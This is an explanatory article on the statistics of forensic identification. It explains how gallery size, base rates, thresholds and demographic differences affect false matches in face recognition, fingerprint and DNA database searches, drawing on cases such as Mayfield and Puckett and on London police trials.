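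A few close lookalikes can greatly reduce a system's accuracy. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) tested an older program, FaceNet, on matching a computer-generated face to the same person among six portraits. When the other five portraits were the most similar faces in a set of 8,000 people, FaceNet was right 75.5% of the time. With five less similar faces, it was right 94.9% of the time. A newer program, ArcFace, scored 95.6% even against the closest lookalikes, so better software does reduce the problem, but ArcFace scored only 82.7% on real photographs.

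Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, propose a way to recognise a chance lookalike when the gallery holds several pictures of each person. If a stranger ranks first because of a shared expression, a beard or the lighting, the stranger's other pictures, which lack that feature, should rank much lower. If the top candidate is the person being searched for, their other pictures should also rank near the top. In a trial with sharp images of white women, half of the searches were for someone in the gallery. When another picture of the top candidate ranked second, the woman being searched for was in the gallery about 85% of the time. The method doesn't work for anyone with only one picture on file.

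### The right person still comes first

Vendors can truthfully say that accuracy hardly changes as galleries grow, if by accuracy they mean how often the right person ranks first. In NIST's tests of programs from 2018, the most accurate one failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches for people who were in a gallery of 640,000. With 12 million people in the gallery, the figure was 0.31%. For the better programs, this miss rate grew roughly in proportion to N^0.06, where N is the number of people in the gallery. At that rate, a gallery would have to become about 100,000 times larger for the miss rate to double.

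Even a close lookalike usually scores lower than another decent photograph of the right person. A larger gallery raises the highest score among strangers but doesn't change the right person's score, so the right person loses first place only when that score is low. NIST found that ageing and the choice of program mattered more than gallery size.

This result covers only searches run without a threshold for people who are in the gallery. When NIST set a threshold so that no more than 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the 12-million-person gallery returned anybody, the best program in the comparison missed 7.9% of the people it should have found, and all but two missed more than 10%. The threshold had to be that strict to keep out the closest lookalikes.

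Some of those lookalikes are relatives. When one twin was in the gallery, pictures of the other often scored above even NIST's strictest threshold. Twins make up about 3% of recent American births, and NIST estimated that its collection of 12.3 million people included hundreds of thousands of them. An average FMR does not show how much a person's risk of a false match can change, from almost none to near certainty, when their twin is arrested and added to the gallery.

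Gallery size matters more when the probe image is poor. Pangelinan and colleagues, who accept a match only if ten versions of the software agree on it, increased the number of enrolled people from 2,500 to 12,500. With sharp photographs, all ten versions still agreed in every mated search. With moderately shrunken photographs, agreement fell from 91.4% to 84.3%, and with the smallest it fell from 46.3% to 33.2%. False agreement on a stranger became slightly rarer, because with more strangers enrolled the versions were less likely to pick the same one. Under this rule, the police lose correct matches as the gallery grows, whereas with a fixed threshold they mainly get more false ones. In both galleries, image quality made a much bigger difference than the number of people.

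### Brandon Mayfield and the fingerprint from Madrid

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which searched a file of tens of millions of people. The computer returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, two colleagues agreed, and the FBI called the match a "100% positive identification" in an affidavit.

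Agents arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks. An independent, court-appointed expert also decided that the print was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, examined the errors. The two men's prints were unusually similar, and the review identified the size of the database as one reason the search found such a close match. It also criticised the examiners for reasoning backwards. After finding several points of real agreement, they began to see details in the blurred print from Madrid that were actually in Mayfield's.

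The software listed the most similar prints on file, as it was designed to do. The real source was not on the list, so this was in effect a non-mated search. Suppose that only one pair of strangers in ten million had prints as similar as these (an invented figure). Such a resemblance would have been strong evidence if the police had compared the print with just one suspect's. But when they search a file of tens of millions of people, they should expect to find a print that similar by chance.

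### John Puckett and the DNA database

DNA evidence usually comes with a random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random has the same profile as the sample. This probability is analogous to the FMR.

In 1972 a man murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in San Francisco. About three decades later, analysts compared a DNA profile from the crime with some 338,000 profiles in California's offender database. The only match was John Puckett, who had earlier convictions for rape. The sample had decayed and yielded only part of a profile, so the random match probability was high for DNA evidence, about one in 1.1 million. The jury in People v. Puckett heard that figure and convicted him in 2008.

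The defence wanted the jury to hear another figure, one in three, but the judge excluded it. That figure comes from the approximation N × FMR, since 338,000 divided by 1.1 million is 0.31. The full formula gives 26%, so if the murderer was not in the database, a search like this one would still have matched somebody about a quarter of the time.

### What a database hit proves

Statisticians have argued for decades about which of these figures a court should hear. In *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), the US National Research Council recommended multiplying the match probability by N, the number of people in the database. The match probability describes a test of one unrelated person, but a database search tests everyone on file. If none of them left the sample, the chance that somebody matches anyway is about N times as high. A match is therefore much less surprising after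 338,000 attempts than after one, and the council wanted the number given in court to reflect this.

In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (1996), David Balding and Peter Donnelly disputed the last step. They argue that a court has to decide whether this defendant left the sample, which is a different question from how likely it was that somebody in the database would match. A match is practically certain if the defendant left the sample, and has a one in 1.1 million chance if an unrelated person did. The ratio between those chances is the same whether the police found the defendant through a database or a tip-off. The search also ruled out 337,999 other people, which makes everyone who remains a little more likely to be the source. They conclude that the only match in a database is slightly stronger evidence than a match with the only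 person tested.

Multiplying the size of the database by the probability of a chance match doesn't measure the strength of the case against the defendant. If all 20 million residents of a state were on file and exactly one matched, that person would have to be the source, barring a laboratory error or a visitor to the state. Yet multiplying 20 million by one in 1.1 million gives about 18, which isn't a probability and would make the match seem worthless.

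The council's approach does respond to a real danger. When the police test a suspect after a tip-off, they already have another reason for suspicion. There may be no other evidence against a person found through a database, and a jury that hears "one in 1.1 million" may overlook the difference. Balding and Donnelly would account for the lack of other evidence by starting from a low probability that the defendant is the source, without changing the strength of the match.

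Suppose that 2 million men, including everyone in the database, could have committed the murder, and that before the search each was equally likely to be the murderer. About 1.66 million of them are not in the database, and on average 1.5 of those would match by chance. The probability that the one man who matched is the source is then 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. If the police had instead tested one man picked at random from the 2 million and he had matched, the probability would be 35%, because they would not have ruled out anyone else. The search therefore strengthens the evidence slightly, but even with a match probability of one in 1.1 million, the man is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. The 2 million figure is invented, and other evidence could raise the 40% a great deal.

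Applying the council's multiplied figure to the database as a whole gives the same 40%. Before the search, the chance that the source is in the database is 338,000 in 2 million, or 17%. A single match is about 3.3 times as likely if he is in the database as if he isn't, which raises the 17% to 40%. It would be wrong to apply the factor of 3.3 to one man's starting chance of 1 in 2 million, because that would count the size of the search against the evidence twice.

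The two sides are therefore answering different questions. The council's figure is the FPIR, which is how often a search of this database would match somebody if the source were not in it. An agency deciding whether to buy or run a system needs that number. A jury has to decide whether this particular match is correct, and Balding and Donnelly's method estimates the probability that it is. Neither one in 1.1 million nor one in three is the probability that Puckett was innocent, and reading the first that way is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

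The FBI's DNA Advisory Board recognised in 2000 that both the rarity of a profile and the chance of finding it in a database are of interest. California's Supreme Court held in People v. Nelson (2008) that after a database search, prosecutors may present the rarity figure without multiplying it by the size of the database, because only the defendant is on trial. That is a good reason to admit the rarity figure, but a weaker one for keeping the multiplied figure from the jury, which could have used it to understand how easily such a search produces a match.

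Balding and Donnelly's argument is weaker for faces than for DNA. It relies on the search ruling out everybody else in the gallery, but NIST cautions that face recognition programs are not built to exclude people, because a low score can come from a poor picture of the right person. The argument also requires a reliable false match rate for images as bad as the probe, and police rarely have one.

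An earlier National Research Council committee proposed a different safeguard in 1992. Analysts would find the suspect with one set of DNA markers, then test other markers and give the court only the probability for those. The nearest equivalent after a face search is evidence unrelated to appearance, such as phone records or a fingerprint. An officer who compares the two faces again is largely checking the same resemblance that put the candidate at the top of the list.

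## Base rates and the share of matches that are correct

The 40% in the Puckett example depended on an assumption about how many men could have committed the murder. Estimating the probability that a match is correct always requires a starting figure like this. For one defendant it comes from the other evidence, and for a system that runs thousands of searches it is the base rate, the share of searches for which the right person is in the gallery.

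### From error rates to PPV

Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches at the rates that the National Physical Laboratory measured for the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.80, a TPIR of 99.0% and an FPIR of 2.7%. If the right person is in the gallery half the time, the 5,000 mated searches produce 4,950 correct matches and the 5,000 non-mated ones produce 135 false matches. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of reported matches that are correct, is 4,950 out of 5,085, or 97%. For any base rate,

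PPV = (base rate × TPIR) / (base rate × TPIR + (1 − base rate) × FPIR)

| Base rate | Correct matches | False matches | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 135 | 97% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 216 | 90% |
| 5% | 495 | 257 | 66% |
| 1% | 99 | 267 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 270 | 4% |

The software and the threshold are the same in every row. As the base rate falls, correct matches almost disappear, while false matches at most double because many searches were already non-mated. PPV drops to a half when the base rate is about equal to the FPIR, here at 2.65%.

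The formula treats a mated search as correct if the right person scores above the threshold, even if strangers do too, so the share of returned candidates who are the right person is somewhat lower than the PPV. For the full Police National Database, the binomial model predicts an FPIR of over 90% at this threshold. With an FPIR of 90% and a base rate of 50%, the PPV would be 52%, so an operator would learn almost nothing from a search returning somebody.

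### Why police rarely know the base rate

A police force can't directly count its mated searches, those where the person is in the database, because it doesn't know who is in each probe when it runs the search. If a search returns nobody, the suspect may have no police record, or the software may have missed him. Solved cases are a poor guide because some were solved by a successful search, and every successful search is mated. The base rate also varies with the type of case. A prolific shoplifter probably has a custody photograph, while an unidentified body may belong to somebody who was never arrested.

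A force can calculate a minimum PPV without knowing the base rate, because false matches in non-mated searches can't make up a larger share of all searches than the FPIR. If 20% of searches return a match and the FPIR is 2.7%, at least 17.3% of all searches return a correct match, so the PPV is at least 86%. But the force needs the FPIR for its own gallery and images. If that were 17%, the minimum PPV would be only 15%.

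The force could get a better estimate of the base rate by auditing cases that it later solved by other means, such as a confession, and checking whether the offender's photograph was in the gallery on the day of the search. The sample would be biased, because offenders whom the police identify are more likely than others to have a record, but it would distinguish a base rate of 50% from one of 5%.

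### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A well-known official warning about base rates concerns lie detectors. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. American agencies have used polygraphs to question crime suspects and to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a test that scores 0.90 on an accuracy index where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The council considered 0.90 better than real polygraphs achieve.

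| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to look for 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. With the second, the agency could report an accuracy of 99.5% while missing 8 of the 10 spies. Its accuracy would be 99.9% if it dropped the test and cleared everyone.

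The council also calculated how the test would perform on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. It concluded that people who trust the polygraph in criminal investigations should not assume it is fit for screening. The same caution applies to a face search that works well for detectives with a likely suspect and is then used on every unidentified image a police force receives.

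By the National Research Council's calculations, the base rate affects the number of innocent people implicated for each guilty one far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test does. That conclusion holds for tests about as good as the polygraph, whose false positive rate in the Council's example is 16% or, at a stricter threshold, 0.4%. The people sought by live facial recognition are also very rare, but its false alert rate can be a thousand times lower than 0.4%. A low base rate does not make PPV low if the FPIR is even lower.

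Medicine also screens for rare conditions with imperfect tests. The council observes that doctors who do this either start with a test far more accurate than the polygraph or can follow up with a better one, and that the polygraph has no better follow-up test. An officer at a live deployment often has a better check available, because the person who set off the alert can show identity documents, but that person still has to be stopped.

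### Eight correct matches out of 42

The early London trials produced two error rates that seemed impossible to reconcile. The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex watched the last six tests from the control rooms and the street. They counted 46 matches and considered 42 of them eligible for analysis.

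Officers looked at the two pictures and dismissed 16 of the 42 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 they did stop, 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one.

The police preferred to give an error rate of about one in 1,000, as the statistician Thomas Lumley explains in *Facial recognition*. They divided the errors by all the faces scanned, which Lumley puts in the tens of thousands. The 16 dismissed matches and 14 mistaken stops make 30 known errors, so a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 30,000 faces scanned.

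| Fraction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches per match | 8 / 42 | 19% |
| Correct matches per match with a known outcome | 8 / 38 | 21% |
| Correct matches per person stopped | 8 / 22 | 36% |
| Known errors per face scanned | 30 / about 30,000 | 0.1% |

All four results describe the same six days. The police figure is roughly the risk to a person who walked past the cameras. The 36% is the chance that a person officers stopped was the person on the watchlist, so it bears most directly on whether the stops were justified.

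Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, called the system "81 per cent inaccurate". This was less careful than the researchers' own figure because it counts the four people lost in the crowd as errors. Known errors make up 71% of the matches, so the true share of wrong matches is between 71% and 81%. The police attacked the findings, although they had earlier declined to reply to a draft.

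Lumley objects to the police figure because not using the software at all would have had an even lower error rate. He also asks what error rate would be acceptable. He notes that medicine tolerates screening tests with higher error rates than this, but those patients consent to the test and to any follow-up. People walking through Stratford had much less choice. At some of the test sites, avoiding the cameras meant a detour of up to 18 minutes.

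### Two London police forces with the same false alert rate

The Metropolitan Police's results have improved enormously since then, with only 10 false alerts among 2,077 between September 2024 and September 2025.

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began its own trial at London stations in February 2026. A June count gave it the same false alert rate of 0.0003%, but that count is now out of date. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 500,000 faces scanned, still with one false match and no arrests from facial recognition. The face counts come from press reports, but the force confirmed in August that there had been no correct match (quoted in Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*).

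| Deployments | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to June 2026 | about 3.0 million | 1,664 | 10 | 0.0003% | 99.4% |
| British Transport Police, by June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0% |

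By the per-face measure, the railway system that found nobody is now slightly better than the one that found more than 2,000 people.

The second row totals the entries in the Metropolitan Police deployment log. Its correct alerts include about 30 that the log lists as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, the PPV would be over 97%.

At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rates, 500,000 faces would have produced one or two false alerts and about 330 correct ones. The railway trial produced one false alert, as expected, but no correct ones. A PPV of zero based on a single alert means little, but bad luck can't explain the absence of hundreds of correct alerts.

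The closest comparison is a trial in Croydon, south London, where police fixed cameras to lampposts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that the trial scanned more than 470,000 people over six months and led to one false alert and 173 arrests. The numbers of faces and false alerts are almost the same as in the railway trial. If each arrest followed a correct alert, the PPV in Croydon was at least 99.4%.

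### How the watchlist and the location change PPV

The software probably does not explain the difference. British Transport Police use NEC's NeoFace M40, which the National Physical Laboratory tested for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

Each person on a watchlist adds a small chance of a false alert for everyone who walks past the camera, but adds a chance of a correct alert only if they are likely to walk past it themselves. If a force doubles its watchlist by adding people who are just as likely to pass the camera as those already on it, correct and false alerts both roughly double and PPV stays about the same. If the people added live far away, only the false alerts increase. The Essex researchers saw no clear relationship between the size of a watchlist and the number of alerts, which fits this reasoning, though 46 alerts are too few to test it.

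In Croydon, police drew up a new watchlist for each deployment, and 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had been committed locally. The cameras therefore scanned many people who lived or shopped in the area, and the watchlists included people who had offended there. British Transport Police describe the railway's population as transient, and their watchlist was narrower, limited to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault.

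Wanted people do pass through stations. During the railway deployments, officers arrested four people wanted by other forces, without help from the cameras. On three days in 2026, Metropolitan Police cameras in the streets beside London Bridge and Waterloo stations scanned about 55,000 faces and produced 19 alerts, none recorded as false. At that rate, 500,000 faces would have produced about 170 alerts. The crowd inside a station differs from the crowd outside, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 170 alerts and none.

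That leaves the watchlist, the threshold and the position of the cameras. British Transport Police say they set a "deliberately high threshold" to reduce misidentification. Jaffer takes this to mean that only serious offenders qualified for the watchlist, but the force may have meant the similarity score required for a match. If so, the system may have missed wanted people it would have flagged with the Metropolitan Police's settings. The force could test this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras, as the German authorities did in trials in Berlin. If the system recognised the volunteers, then probably hardly anyone on the real watchlist came by.

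The rate of correct alerts varies widely by location, even within one force. On three visits to Brixton in 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded 75 correct alerts among about 109,000 faces, or one in 1,460. On three visits to Leicester Square, a tourist area, it recorded 15 among 95,000, or one in 6,340. The threshold was the same, and the watchlists were about the same size. In Western Australia, three operations at the Perth Royal Show led to one arrest for every 74,600 faces, according to figures relayed by Bot Mutiny, compared with one for every 11,300 across the whole trial.

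If one in 1,000 faces triggered a false alert, as in the early trials, PPV would be about 41% in Brixton and 14% in Leicester Square. At one in 300,000, it would be high in both places. A low false alert rate can therefore keep PPV high even where few people on the watchlist walk past, but there can be no correct alerts if none do.

### PPV describes a deployment

The police can reasonably object to judging their software by positive predictive value (PPV), because PPV depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past, and the developer controls neither. The same program could have a PPV of 99% on one street and zero on another without any change in its ability to tell faces apart. To compare programs, a buyer should use the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and false positive identification rate (FPIR), measured on the same images and gallery.

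Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of matches that are correct, is now high in London. According to the South West Londoner, the share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The claim that four out of five matches are wrong is based on tests from before 2020.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alerts. If the six early tests covered 30,000 faces, correct alerts have become about two and a half times as frequent per face, while false alerts have become about 300 times rarer. The force's false alert rate is also lower than the government's worst-case figure for the system, one in 6,000 faces, which would have meant about 525 false alerts in 2024–25 and a PPV of about 80%.

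The per-face rate is still useful for estimating how many people a national programme will wrongly flag. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police scanned 8.6 million faces in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before. At London's rate, 8.6 million scans would produce about 27 false alerts. The BBC reported that eight of London's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, so the errors might not be spread evenly across racial groups.

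But a per-face false alert rate is a poor target. When the Home Office tried live recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, it aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, leading to two interventions and no false alerts. Seven false alerts would also have met the target, but then only two of the nine alerts would have been correct. The police quoted the same 0.1% figure, as one in 1,000, for the early London trials.

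A high PPV also does not show that the stops were worthwhile. London had 2,067 correct alerts and 962 arrests in 2024–25, so more than half of the correct alerts did not end in an arrest. Some of these led to checks on people under court-imposed conditions, who may have been obeying them. In the early trials, the system also flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Those alerts counted as correct because the faces matched, even though the watchlist was out of date.

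Cameras with a PPV of zero could still be useful, because some people may stay away from them. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, distinguishes between a shop, which succeeds if thieves don't come in, and police who are trying to catch people (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). British Transport Police reported less crime during their deployments but attributed this to the wider operation and the extra officers.

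### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose an officer receives an alert and knows that only 0.0003% of passers-by set off a false one. The officer concludes that the person in front of the camera is 99.9997% likely to be the wanted man. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. The officer has mistaken the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matched is innocent.

In London in 2024–25, about one in 315,000 scanned faces set off a false alert, and one in 208 alerts was false. In the railway trial, the only person who set off an alert had been misidentified.

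Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake, arguing that a match proves nothing because other people would also match by chance. In the Puckett example, about 1.8 unrelated men in a population of 2 million would share the DNA profile by chance. The match therefore reduces 2 million possible sources to two or three, which is strong evidence, though not enough to convict on its own.

### The likelihood ratio

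Forensic scientists avoid both mistakes by reporting how much the evidence should change the odds, and leaving the starting odds to the court. They use the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if it is the same person / chance of this evidence if it is someone else

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a search that returns a match above the threshold, the ratio is approximately TPIR divided by FPIR. At a threshold of 0.80, that is 99.0% divided by 2.7%, or about 37. If half of the searches are mated, the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the match raises them to 37 to 1, or 97%, as in the first table. If 1% are mated, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and the match raises them to about 37 to 99, or 27%. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of searches that are mated.

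As with the DNA database, the ratio must be combined with the right starting odds. A ratio based on the FPIR belongs with the odds that the right person is in the gallery, and one based on the FMR belongs with the much smaller odds that a particular person is the right one. Combining the ratio for a single comparison with the starting odds for a whole gallery gives a probability that is far too high.

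### What a similarity score is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio of 37 is an average over all matches scoring above 0.80, and most correct matches score far above 0.80. A reader can estimate ratios for narrower score bands by subtracting the laboratory's rates at one threshold from those at the next.

| Score of the match | Share of mated searches | Share of non-mated searches | Likelihood ratio |
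|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 91.9% | 0.0% | Too few false matches to calculate |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | About 28 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | About 0.6 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | About 0.05 |

A match that scores between 0.80 and 0.85 clears the threshold, but a score in that range is slightly more typical of a stranger than of the right person. Even if half of all searches were mated, only about 39% of the matches in that band would be correct, compared with 97% of all matches above the threshold. An investigator who hears only that the system "found a match" cannot tell whether its score fell in that band.

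The ratio for the top row can't be calculated, because the laboratory saw no false matches at 0.90 or above and the denominator would be zero. The true ratio may be in the thousands, but a test with 401 volunteers is too small to distinguish a ratio of several thousand from one of a million. DNA analysts can reach ratios that large because they know how common each part of a profile is and can multiply the frequencies. A face template has no parts that anyone can treat this way, so the ratio for a face has to come from counting how often real pairs of people reach a given score.

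Those pairs also have to resemble the case. The ratios in the table come from good photographs and a gallery of about 180,000 images, and they would be different for a blurred still from a shop camera searched against 16.5 million images. To give a court a defensible figure, an expert would need many images of identified people from similar cameras, including strangers who look as much like the suspect as the top results of a large search usually do. Without that material, the expert can report that the software ranked the suspect first, but not how much this should change the odds.

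## Differences in error rates between demographic groups

The likelihood ratio of 37 depends on an FPIR of 2.7%, which is an average over 401 volunteers. When the laboratory searched for volunteers who were not in the gallery, almost no searches for White volunteers returned anybody above the threshold, but about one in ten searches for Black women did.

### The groups behind an FPIR of 2.7%

The National Physical Laboratory broke down the Cognitec results by sex, ethnicity and age. "Asian" in its report covers people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds.

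| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.90 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

The row for Black volunteers is an average of two very different rates. The FPIR also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference between Asian and Black volunteers was not.

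These gaps also affect the share of matches that are correct, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). With a base rate of 5%, the average rates gave a PPV of 66%. With the same base rate in each group, the PPV would be 35% for searches for Black women and 99% for searches for White people. An investigator who assumed 66% for both would trust matches for Black women too much and matches for White people too little.

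The average also depends on whom the tester recruits. White people made up 42% of the volunteers but 82% of the population in the 2021 census. If the laboratory had recruited in census proportions, the same software at the same threshold would have had an overall FPIR of about 0.7%.

### One threshold for every group

A fixed threshold applies the same cutoff score to every group, but the groups' scores differ. Asian volunteers tended to get high similarity scores when compared with their own portraits and with those of strangers, so the software seldom missed them but often confused them with someone else. Black men tended to get low scores in both comparisons.

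At a threshold of 0.90, no stranger scored high enough to match, so the only visible gap is in misses. The software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. At 0.80 it found nearly everyone, and the visible gap is in false matches. With no threshold, both gaps almost vanish, because the right person nearly always ranks first and every search for someone not in the database returns strangers. A seller could therefore choose a setting that makes it true to report that the software finds every group equally well, or another that makes it true to report that no group suffers false matches.

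At a match threshold of 0.85, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people. The National Physical Laboratory judged this gap not statistically significant, and it counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant. That rule is too lenient for a small test, because a test with 60 Black women can produce too few errors to confirm even a serious gap. The FPIR would probably be much higher on the full Police National Database.

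NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, advises operators to set the threshold based on the group with the most false matches. In the British figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would cut the FPIR for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, but it would raise the share of Black men whom the software misses from 1.1% to 4.7%. The advice is sound where a false match does more harm than a miss, but the change harms different people from those it protects. The higher threshold that British police chiefs ordered and then withdrew in 2024 would have involved the same trade-off.

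### The gallery model for several groups

The binomial model of the gallery used one FMR for all pairs of strangers. NIST extends it by giving each pair of groups its own rate. For a person from group i who is not in the gallery,

FPIR(i) = 1 − (1 − FMR(i,1))^n₁ × (1 − FMR(i,2))^n₂ × …

where FMR(i,1) is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group 1, and n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery. When the rates are small, this comes close to a sum:

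FPIR(i) ≈ FMR(i,1) × n₁ + FMR(i,2) × n₂ + …

NIST illustrates the formula with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Comparisons of two different women produce a false match once in 100,000, comparisons of two different men once in 10 million, and comparisons of a woman with a man never. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery produces 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2 false matches on average, and the same search for a man produces 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.008. The table gives the exact false positive identification rates (FPIRs) and shows how they change when one group's enrolment doubles.

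| Gallery | FPIR for women | FPIR for men |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 women, 80,000 men | 18% | 0.8% |
| 40,000 women, 80,000 men | 33% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 women, 160,000 men | 18% | 1.6% |

Women make up a fifth of the original gallery but account for nearly all the false matches. Adding more women to the gallery makes false matches more common for women but not for men. The overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) depends on who the operator searches for. It is 9.5% for searches of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 1.7% for searches of 100 women and 1,900 men.

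False matches are less common in mixed pairs, though the zero exaggerates the difference. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of its results for one-to-one comparisons, attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy, which people of the same sex, age and ancestry are more likely to share. These errors occur even with excellent photographs. Training adds to the effect, because software trained on few faces from a group is less able to tell them apart. The difference is smaller among young people, since NIST found substantial numbers of false matches between boys and girls aged 12 to 20. It may also be smaller in a city like London than in NIST's tests, which used people born in widely separated regions with little recent migration between them.

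According to NIST, specialists widely believe that false matches between fingerprints or between irises don't depend on demographic group. If so, everyone who isn't in the gallery runs the same risk of a false match, and the people wrongly returned come from each group in proportion to its enrolment.

Face recognition software that treats all groups alike can still produce unequal FPIRs. Suppose that people in every group falsely match strangers from their own group once in 10 million comparisons and never match strangers from other groups. In a gallery with 100,000 people from one group and 900,000 from another, the FPIRs are 1% for the smaller group and 9% for the larger. Who the police enrol therefore affects each group's FPIR even if the developer has removed every difference in FMR. Black people account for about 10% of the arrests that the National Physical Laboratory cites and 4% of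 the population, so a custody database exposes them to more than twice the risk of a false match that they would face if enrolment reflected the population.

The make-up of a gallery can also reverse which group gets more false matches. The laboratory's gallery held about 30,000 images from each combination of sex and ethnicity. If the Police National Database resembles the arrest figures, about 69% of its 16.5 million records show White men and 1% show Black women. At a threshold of 0.75, the laboratory measured an FPIR of 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for White men. If the model is used to scale these rates up to the database, a search for a Black woman who is not on file would return about three strangers on average, and a search for a White man about six. These estimates are rough because they treat all members of a group as equally easy to confuse and ignore matches between groups,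 but they are reason enough not to assume that a gap measured on a balanced gallery will be the same on a real one.

### Whom the police search for

A person already in the gallery faces a different risk, which is appearing in the results of a search for somebody else. This risk depends on how often the police search for people who look like that person. The National Physical Laboratory estimated it by counting who came first in the non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.70, then reweighting the probes to match the census and the arrest figures.

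| Group of the top candidate | Equal numbers of probes | Probes as in the census | Probes as in the arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 15% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 15% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 16% | 29% |
| Searches that return anybody | 34% | 15% | 13% |

Because the gallery was balanced, readers can compare the shares directly. With equal numbers of probes from each group, a Black woman in the gallery was about nine times as likely as a White man to be the top candidate. A White man was about three times as likely as a Black woman to be the top candidate when the probes matched the demographics of arrests. The laboratory concludes that the demographics of the probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

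The table supports that conclusion, but the bias remains. White men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the top candidates, while Black women account for 1% of the arrests and 9% of the candidates. An enrolled Asian man is at almost the same risk as an enrolled White man, although the arrests include nearly ten times as many White men. The arrest figures are also only a stand-in for the people a force actually searches for. A force that wants to know the risk to people in its database has to record those searches, and the result will depend partly on which crimes it chooses to investigate.

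### From NIST's 2019 report to its current results

Much of the public argument about demographic differences in face recognition goes back to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), an American study that ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million official photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several programs from China instead had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which is consistent with training data being part of the cause.

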